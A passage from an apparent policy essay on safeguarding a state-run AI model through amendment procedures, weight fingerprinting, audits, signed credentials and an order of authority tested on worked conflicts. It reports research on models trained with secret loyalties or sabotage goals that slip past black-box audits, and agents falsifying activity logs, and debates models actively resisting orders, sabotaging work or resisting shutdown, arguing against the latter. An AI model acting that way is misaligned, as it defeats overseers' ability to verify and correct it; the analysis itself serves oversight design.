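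The paper is least definite about who should interpret an unclear rule. If the model follows what the drafters meant, they may have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. If it defers to an official committee, the committee could interpret the rules to give itself power. If it relies on its own reading, it may accept a loophole that no one foresaw. The paper recommends testing the text on a huge number of strange cases before anyone uses it. A state could also treat any new interpretation that changes the model's behaviour as an amendment requiring the same approvals.

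### Two plans for a state project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a single US government AI project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She proposes a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would empower to approve or block major steps, such as training a much larger model. Steps that are hard to reverse would need a supermajority. One model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party.

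Her board would judge technical safety, and she excludes the concentration of power from her scope. An amendment ranking the president above the courts might therefore never reach the board, because a model could follow it without any technical fault. A state that adopted her plan would need to include specification changes among the steps that require a vote. It would also have to protect the board members' jobs, which may be difficult in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

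Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for drafting a template for a state AI project now, because a government would probably start such a project during a crisis and use whatever plans already existed.

| Safeguard | Hastings-Woodhouse | Forethought's policy ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | A board with binding votes | A board on which several interests have seats |
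| Audit | An internal team, perhaps under a special inspector general | Compulsory outside audits, and more capacity for Congress's own auditor |
| Records | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders and auditors | Full logs of government AI use, kept as federal records |
| Legislators | Inspectors' reports to Congress, with secrets cut from the public version | Automatic warnings to a committee or court, and freedom for whistleblowers to speak to Congress |
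| Expiry dates | None | Yes |

The rule on logs would change current practice considerably, since government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data. Federal agencies must keep their records unless set rules allow them to be destroyed. Keeping records does not make them public, and secret logs could stay closed for decades, but later investigators would have logs to examine.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that the US bodies now in a position to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch, which creates a conflict of interest. These bodies have good reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but little reason to check whether it favours the president. The three authors want Congress to create its own evaluator and suggest that, until it does, outside researchers test the commercial models that many officials use.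 Those tests would reveal little about a version that a state lab built only for the army.

### One amendment and three consents

Suppose a state combines these ideas in a procedure for amending its specification. The executive proposes a change, the legislature votes on it, and an independent auditor tests the retrained model. All three must then sign the same package, which contains the new text, the new weights and the standard system messages. Data centres load only packages with three valid digital signatures.

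The minister who wanted the names of everyone near a bombing now has to use this procedure. A root rule on private information stops her, so she proposes an exception for "requests from a security minister in a terrorism investigation". The lab trains a trial version, and the auditor gives it 600 test requests (all numbers in this example are invented). In 40 of them, the model hands over names because a junior official says the minister approved.

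The auditor declines to sign. The ministry narrows the exception to searches authorised by a judge's warrant, sets it to expire in 12 months, and has the lab retrain the model. The new version passes, the auditor publishes the results, and the legislature approves the change after a debate. Once all three have signed, the data centres load the new version, which gives the minister the names only with a warrant.

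After 12 months the exception ends unless all three sign again. The lab must therefore maintain a second version of the model that lacks the exception but has the past year's security fixes. Otherwise officials would have to choose between a model with an expired exception and an outdated one, and they would probably extend the exception.

Requiring all three signatures makes a harmful amendment hard to pass, but it also lets anyone who has captured one body block a useful amendment. The table assumes that each body independently has a 10% chance of being captured.

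| | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Captured bodies needed to pass a harmful amendment | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of that | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Captured bodies needed to block a useful amendment | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of that | 27.1% | 2.8% |

Under the any-two rule, a party that wins both the executive and the legislature can change the specification without the auditor's signature. For changes that weaken a root rule, requiring all three signatures is safer, even though some good amendments will fail.

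Ministers and legislators cannot test a model themselves, so if a captured auditor certifies one with a hidden loyalty, they may approve it in good faith. A second technical team with the same access, appointed by the opposition, would make this less likely. The procedure also needs protection from ordinary legislation, or a majority could abolish the auditor before proposing its amendment to the specification.

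Changes can be delayed if they need approval from the legislature, which may be in recess for weeks. If silence counted as consent, a minister could get amendments through unreviewed by submitting them on the last day before the break. If it counted as refusal, a dangerous fault could remain in the model until the members returned. The state could let the auditor alone add a restriction for 30 days, while still requiring all three signatures to remove one. But a restriction can also be abused, for example to stop the model from answering the courts. Temporary restrictions should therefore apply to every user equally and not change the ranking of principals.

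An amendment might have to be secret, for example because it concerns a surveillance method that suspects could avoid if they knew about it. Legislators from each major party and some of the auditor's staff, all with security clearance, could read the text and vote in private. As with a secret order from a minister, the public would learn only that the amendment existed and when it expired. The state could also publish a digital fingerprint of the text, which is a short code computed from the file. If the text later became public, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered the document.

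Private consent is still weaker, because the legislators cannot consult outside experts or warn voters. A secret amendment should therefore only fill in details under a published rule and never lift a root rule. If a captured executive presents a secret amendment in a crisis while the legislature is away, the old text should stay in force, even if the minister says there is no time to wait.

### Is the approved model the one in use?

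An official could also change the model without changing the specification. Forethought recommends taking a fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking the weights against it. Changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint. The auditor would need its own staff or equipment in the data centre, because a dishonest operator could report the right fingerprint while running another model. System messages and the surrounding software need the same check.

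A matching fingerprint shows that the model is the one the auditor tested, but not that it follows the specification. GovAI, a research centre, argued in February 2026 that developers should explain how they will make their models follow their specifications and report how well they succeed. An auditor could test each rule by giving the model orders, including conflicting orders from different officials, and count how often it fails.

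If the model passes 3,000 randomly chosen test orders without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 orders of the same kind. If the government gives it 100,000 such orders a day, it could still fail almost 100 times a day. The calculation also does not cover orders unlike those in the test, and a secret loyalty might appear only in response to those.

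For this reason the auditor also needs to know how the lab made the model. Forethought proposes giving auditors the training data, the code and the history of changes to it. Inside the lab, separate human teams would control different stages of training, and more than one person would review all the code. These controls must also constrain the director. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend combining secure infrastructure, checks on training data, tests of the finished model and monitoring during use, all of which they consider significantly underdeveloped.

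### What audits for secret loyalties can find

Audits can catch an openly disloyal model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor with an automated assistant identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated system alone caught only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. A state auditor would therefore need people to read transcripts as well as scores.

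Those saboteurs had no training in concealment. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had put into a model. According to Dillingham and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only ask the model questions. Most outside auditors today also lack access to the weights and training data.

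The most direct test of secret loyalties gave worse results. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never exposed the loyalty with any of five questioning techniques, even when they knew which circumstances activated it. Auditors who knew the name and asked directly exposed it in up to 17% of answers, which would be enough for an auditor who repeats the question. But when the researchers mixed the loyal examples with a much larger amount of ordinary training data, the rate fell to 3% or less.

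Checking the training data worked better. Another model could pick out suspicious examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the share fell. This is good evidence for giving auditors the training data, but the check depends on the lab handing over all of it.

These were small models with a loyalty that outsiders had installed. In a capable model, a loyalty might be harder to detect or might show in more situations. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to misbehave. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested Anthropic's models for such problems, describes these evaluations as "still nascent".

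The people most likely to benefit from a secret loyalty in a state project form a fairly short list, which helps an auditor. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a specific beneficiary gives defenders something to look for. The auditor could send the model pairs of requests that differ only in whether they would help the president, the lab's director or an opposition leader, and compare the answers. A consistent difference would justify refusing to sign. Finding no difference would rule out only the loyalties that those requests would have revealed.

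The auditor should also avoid relying on the lab's own models to run these tests, because those models could share the loyalty and conceal it. Models from a competing lab would be safer, if the state still allows one to operate.

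## The cases compared, and an order of authority tested on conflicts

A state that has protected its specification against tampering still has to decide what the model should do when officials disagree. The cases so far differ on this.

| Case | Who may instruct | What outranks the instruction | How to object | Who decides next | What is published | When refusal is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
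| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, developers, users | Root rules, then any higher level | The model states its disagreement | The higher-ranked principal, except on root rules | The Spec, perhaps without some details | The instruction conflicts with a higher one |
| Any-lawful-use term | The defence ministry | The law, usually as the ministry's lawyers read it | The supplier bargains, declines to sell or sues | The ministry, which can change supplier | Little, unless someone sues | The term sets no duty to refuse |
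| Law-following AI | Its principal | A defined set of laws | The agent refuses, or asks a lawyer in hard cases | Unsettled | The laws | The act would break one of those laws |
| British official | Ministers | The law and the Civil Service Code | Inside the department, then to the Commission; on spending, by asking for a direction | On spending, the minister | The direction, usually | The act is unlawful or would knowingly mislead |
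| German official | Superiors | Criminal law, human dignity | To two superiors in turn | The second superior | Nothing by default | He can see that the act is an offence, or it violates human dignity |
| American soldier | The military chain of command | The law of war, then higher commanders' rules of engagement | Up the military chain of command | The commander who holds the authority | Little | The order is patently illegal |
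| Australia's central bank | Ministers, by formal order only | The bank's statute | The board writes a statement | Ministers | The order and both sides' statements | The statute sets no such duty |

In every row, something ranks above the person giving the order, even under the Pentagon's contract term. Hernandez Delgado notes that O'Keefe and colleagues based the law-following proposal on agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Agency law rests on the assumption that an agent keeps her own duty to obey the law, whatever her principal wants.

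The cases differ in what an objector must do after losing the argument. A British accounting officer and a central bank must then comply with a lawful order, and a German official usually must too. A law-following AI would keep refusing no matter how many superiors confirmed the order.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we sort the orders by what is wrong with them. Under every system, the objector should comply with an order that is merely wasteful or unwise. Under every system of rules for people, she should refuse one that is plainly a serious crime. The hard cases are orders that are probably unlawful but not criminal, such as an order to withhold a file that a journalist is entitled to see. Germany requires the objector to comply once the order is confirmed, while in Britain a minister's direction cannot authorise anything unlawful.

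*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rule. A user could override a machine's legal or ethical objection if she understands the breach and accepts liability for it, but could not override a refusal that protects bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk. Accepting liability makes sense for a taxi passenger who wants an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital, but means much less from a minister who has immunity or can influence the prosecutors. The protection for bystanders is more useful to a state, because most people affected by a government order are bystanders.

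### An illustrative order of authority

The rules below illustrate how these cases could fit together and are not a draft for any particular state. They run from highest to lowest, except that the last two apply when a message has no verified sender or the other rules give no answer.

| Name | Rule | Source case | A serious alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root rules | Never help to kill or jail people outside the law, to obstruct a court, parliament or election, to run mass surveillance under a secret legal opinion, or to change the model outside the amendment procedure | OpenAI's root rules; the orders at Kafr Qasim and in Seoul | A single root rule to follow the law, which leaves the drafters fewer choices |
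| Court orders | Obey an order that binds the agency until a court lifts it | *M v Home Office* | Follow the government's lawyers, who answer to elected ministers |
| Changes | A minister can change an ordinary rule only by a published order; changing a root rule needs the consent of the executive, legislature and auditor | Orders to central banks | Let ministers change ordinary rules privately, like any employer |
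| Remit | Each office instructs within its own remit, and may narrow a permission from above but not widen it | Rules of engagement | Let the most senior person prevail on every subject |
| Confirmation | Object to a doubtful order; comply if a named senior official confirms it in writing, unless it looks unlawful and its effects are irreversible | German remonstration; British written directions | Refuse whenever the act is probably illegal |
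| Unverified messages | Treat them as information, without authority | OpenAI's lowest level | Obey in an emergency and check afterwards |
| Fallback | If the rules conflict or give no answer, do what the state decided in advance for that task | American troops under a multinational command | Do nothing, as OpenAI's 2025 edition requires when root rules conflict |

The single root rule is attractive because legislators have already written the laws. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when an AI does them at great speed or scale. Searching the purchased phone records is one example. The longer list covers some of these cases, but it also gives its drafters more power.

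The confirmation rule is a compromise on the hard cases. If a senior official confirmed the order, the model would withhold the journalist's file, because the journalist can still sue and get it later, but it would not shred the file.

### How a model could know who is speaking

Most of these rules depend on knowing which office sent a message. A state could establish this with signed credentials. When a new interior minister takes office, a public registry signs a digital statement that whoever holds a certain secret key is the interior minister until a given date. The minister then signs her orders with that key. Software outside the model checks both signatures and labels the message with the sender's office before the model reads it. The model should not do this check because a persuasive message might trick it into accepting a false signature, whereas the wording would not affect the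 software's check.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes credentials that let the holder reveal only the facts a task requires. An intelligence officer could prove, without giving her name, that she is authorized to order a search.

Ministers also need to delegate. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) requires each grant of authority to include only powers contained in the grant before it. Suppose a minister can approve searches of phone, bank and travel records. She passes the power over phone and travel records to a police chief, who passes the power over travel records to an inspector. The inspector cannot approve a bank search, even if the chief tells him to. The software must also be able to trace his authority back to a trusted principal through grants that have not been cancelled.

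The signatures stop anyone from widening the permissions later, but they do not guarantee that the original grant was sensible. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some systems use a model to select the permissions for a task, and the model may select too many.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each action against an up-to-date record of who holds which powers, then issuing a single-use credential. The system also reserves the action's share of any overall limit before the action goes ahead, so if the law allows 50 searches and officials have used 49, two inspectors who apply in the same second can't both get the last one.

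When the minister resigns, the registry revokes her credential, and any new order she signs fails. Revocation does not settle what happens to her old orders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent stores an instruction but not its purpose, and continues after the person who gave it has moved on. The paper recommends giving every standing instruction a named owner and an expiry date. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly requires agents to stop when a timer runs out unless someone confirms a new scope of work. Under such rules, a new minister would have to renew her predecessor's orders or let them lapse.

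A unit that loses its connection cannot learn that someone's credentials have been revoked. If credentials last 24 hours without contact, a dismissed general could keep commanding a cut-off unit's model for a day, but if they last one hour, a loyal general would lose the use of the model after an hour of jamming. Armies would probably want the longer period for defensive tasks and the shorter one for anything that could be used against their own government.

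A valid signature also proves only that someone used the minister's key. She may have lent it to an aide, or someone may be threatening her. The gravest orders could therefore require a second office's signature. The registry needs at least as much protection as the specification, since whoever controls the registry can make the model accept anyone as a minister. Courts should therefore issue their own judges' credentials, and changes to the registry's rules should need the same consents as changes to a root rule.

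### Five conflicts

A social security minister with a backlog of cases orders the model to ignore an ordinary rule in the specification, which requires a caseworker to check every decision to stop someone's benefit. The software confirms her identity. The model finds that she can change the rule only by a published order, so it declines to skip the check and offers to draft the order. Meanwhile it keeps preparing cases for the caseworkers.

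If the minister publishes the order, the lab changes the rule and the model follows it. This may be bad policy, but voters and claimants can see that it is hers. If ministers could change ordinary rules privately, she would clear the backlog sooner, but claimants might learn about the change only when their money stopped.

In the second conflict, a colonel is guarding a ceasefire line. Her rules of engagement let her drones watch the far side, but only her general can approve a strike there. She sees trucks that she believes are carrying rockets and orders the model to attack them. Her credential is valid, but the strike is outside her authority. The model declines to attack, keeps tracking the trucks, and sends the general the trucks' position and the colonel's reasons.

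If the general approves the strike four minutes later, the model then checks the root rules, and it refuses him as well if its cameras show that the trucks are full of families. If the crews start firing rockets at the colonel's troops before the general answers, the colonel can order a response in self-defence. But the trucks might disappear into a town while she waits. A government that finds this risk too high can give colonels the authority in advance, which is better than letting the model decide when a colonel's reasons are good enough.

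In the third conflict, a judge forbids the tax agency to share the files of 3,000 people with the immigration ministry, and the finance minister demands the files by five o'clock. The judge's order arrives through the courts' own channel and names the agency. The model stops sharing those files and tells the minister why. It also has to stop any agents it has given part of the work. OpenAI's rules for delegation already require this, since agents further down must respect a request to stop.

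The minister's lawyers reply that the judge had no jurisdiction. As in *M v Home Office*, that is a matter for an appeal, which the model can help them write. If a higher court suspends the order at four, the model can prepare the files at once but should send them only after an authorised person confirms that the suspension covers them.

If the judge had made an obvious mistake and people would die because of a delay, an emergency hearing would be a better remedy than following the government's lawyers over the judge, provided that a judge is available at night. Following the lawyers would still be defensible in that situation.

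After a disputed election, two people claim to be president. The sitting president's term ends on 1 March. On 20 February, while a court is still reviewing the count, her challenger sends the model orders signed with a key that the registry does not recognise, so the model treats them as information. The sitting president's credential remains valid, so she can continue to govern, but a root rule stops the model from helping her arrest the officials who are counting the votes.

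The president's credential expires on 1 March, whether or not the court has ruled. The specification should name in advance the body that certifies the next president, and the registry should issue a new credential only on that body's decision. If the constitution provides for an acting president, the acting president receives a temporary credential. Otherwise, the model keeps hospitals and pensions running under the fallback rule and accepts no new presidential orders.

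A claim to have won should not affect either credential. If it did, any losing candidate could freeze the government by disputing the result. The fixed end date matters because, without it, a president who has lost could stay in control by prolonging the case.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. That would suit pensions, which both claimants presumably want to pay. A state might instead require both claimants to agree before sending police to the capital. Neither arrangement helps if the court that certifies the winner is corrupt, because the registry would then list the wrong president and only the root rules would limit what the model did for her.

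In the last conflict, a model managing a power grid receives an unsigned message at 3 a.m. in the energy minister's name. According to the message, attackers are about to destroy the grid, the signing system is down, and thousands will die unless the model immediately cuts power to two million people. The warning gives the message no extra authority, and OpenAI tells its models to ask before taking an action with serious consequences if an instruction's origin is unclear. The model therefore leaves the power on, calls the duty engineer and the ministry on numbers it already has, and checks its own sensors.

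If the sensors show an attack on one substation, a standing instruction lets the model disconnect that substation without an order. If the warning is genuine but the sensors show nothing, the model may act too late because it checks first. Obeying first and checking afterwards would avoid that delay, but it would also let anyone who can send a message black out a region. Forgers could exploit this repeatedly, whereas a real minister can usually telephone the control room. The ministry could also keep sealed backup codes in case the signing system fails, and practise using them.

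### Objecting, refusing, reporting and resisting

A model that objects tells someone that an order is wrong but may still carry it out. A model that refuses does not carry out the order but leaves people free to do the work themselves. A model that reports sends the matter to an overseer who did not give the order. A model that actively resists tries to make the order fail, for example by sabotaging the work, deceiving officials or preventing its own shutdown.

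(Some writers use these words differently. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) defines resistance by citizens as lawful refusal to submit to unlawful authority, which here would count only as refusing.)

The argument for letting a model object to an order but not refuse it is that ministers and commanders are accountable and a model is not, and that a model may misunderstand the facts. This is convincing for ordinary policy. But the rule would be terrible for an order like the one at Kafr Qasim, because a model that objected and then helped with the shooting would have protected nobody.

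Refusal deals with those orders without requiring the model to decide whom to warn or predict what a warning would lead to. OpenAI's models largely stop at refusal, but the company monitors their use automatically and, after human review, may refer a threat of serious harm to the police. People therefore decide whether to report. In a state-owned lab, those people might work for the official who gave the order.

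*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system. A report goes first to the organisation's own compliance staff. If they fail to act, an independent auditor and then a regulator can take it up. Urgent cases can skip the first step. Each report is screened for consistency, and abuse of the system is punished. The paper limits whistleblowing to reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the machine, and treats reports about users as exceptions to confidentiality. A state-owned lab would blur this distinction because the state both makes the model and uses it.

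Some reports will also be wrong. If a model handles a million orders a month and wrongly reports one in a thousand (invented figures), the auditor receives 1,000 false accusations a month. This is a good reason to limit reporting to refusals under root rules and to orders that were confirmed after the model objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs in 2026, so the software should write the record rather than the model.

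*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) goes further by discussing agents that recognise when an order may cause harm and intervene on their own. The strongest argument for active resistance is the possibility of a coup. A model that only refuses can be retrained within weeks, and by then the plotters may have won. South Korean officers helped prevent a takeover in 2024 partly by stalling, and some did not openly admit that they were doing so.

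But a forged report of a coup could lead such a model to sabotage a lawful government, and the model's owners could not easily correct the mistake because it would resist them. Developers' rules mostly forbid such resistance. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Even quiet stalling would break such a rule, so the illustrative model would have to refuse openly and send a report to a fixed overseer. This gives up a tactic that worked in Seoul, but that seems worthwhile as long as nobody can reliably tell a model's justified resistance from a malfunction.

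### When doing nothing causes harm

Stopping is often the cautious choice, but in some tasks it causes harm. Suppose a model runs a city's air defences and two generals with equal authority give it opposite orders as 40 drones approach. If the model waits for the generals to agree, the drones will hit the city, but if it fires at everything in the sky, it may hit an airliner. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

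The fallback for this task could be to keep firing at drones that the crew had already identified as hostile under the last valid orders, and to refer every unidentified aircraft to a named officer. Commanders would have to choose this fallback before an attack, while they have time to debate it.

Benefit payments need a different fallback. Suppose a court rules on Thursday evening that the formula for a benefit is unlawful, and the model is due to pay two million people on Friday. If it stops, some of them cannot buy food or pay rent. If it pays the previous week's amounts and each is wrong by £10 on average, up to £20 million is overpaid or underpaid. The agency can correct most of those errors later but can't undo an eviction, so the model should pay the previous week's amounts.

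Continuing would be wrong if the model were collecting money instead. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged incomes to calculate welfare recipients' alleged debts, and a Royal Commission found the method unlawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites researchers who blame the failure partly on the lack of any way to escalate a doubtful decision. A benefits model should therefore keep paying people during a legal dispute but stop raising new debts against them.

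Refusals can also enforce bad rules, as Pattison and colleagues warn. A benefits model that refused to explain how to get round an absurd requirement could leave someone without money, just as stopping the payment would. The auditor should therefore review refusals and stoppages as well as completed orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly recommend recording and reviewing AI supervisors' decisions not to act, as well as their actions.

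### A veto for the drafters

An elected leader could object that this gives the people who draft the specification a veto over her. She may have won an election on a promise to expand surveillance, then find that a few unelected lawyers and engineers have trained the state's own model to refuse. Their successors would interpret the text, and she could not dismiss a root rule as she might dismiss an obstructive official. Lawfare makes a related criticism of Anthropic's constitution, that it borrows the authority of public law for a company's product. A state-owned lab could do the same, and its documents would look more official.

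The best reply is that someone will have this power whether or not the state writes the rules down. A model with no root rules still has behavior learned in training, and whoever controls its training and system messages can change that behavior without telling voters. A published specification at least shows the leader what she would have to change. She can change ordinary rules by a published order and root rules with the legislature's help. She can also ask human officials to carry out any lawful policy that the model refuses.

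That last option is the weakest part of the reply. If the state has replaced most of its investigators with the model, its refusal will in practice stop the policy. The drafters' power therefore grows as the government employs fewer people who could do the work instead.

A state has a stronger reason than OpenAI to keep its root rules few, because each one limits governments that voters have not yet elected. It could also require each new legislature to vote on the list. This would renew the rules' democratic basis, but it would also let a new majority remove the rule that protects the next election.
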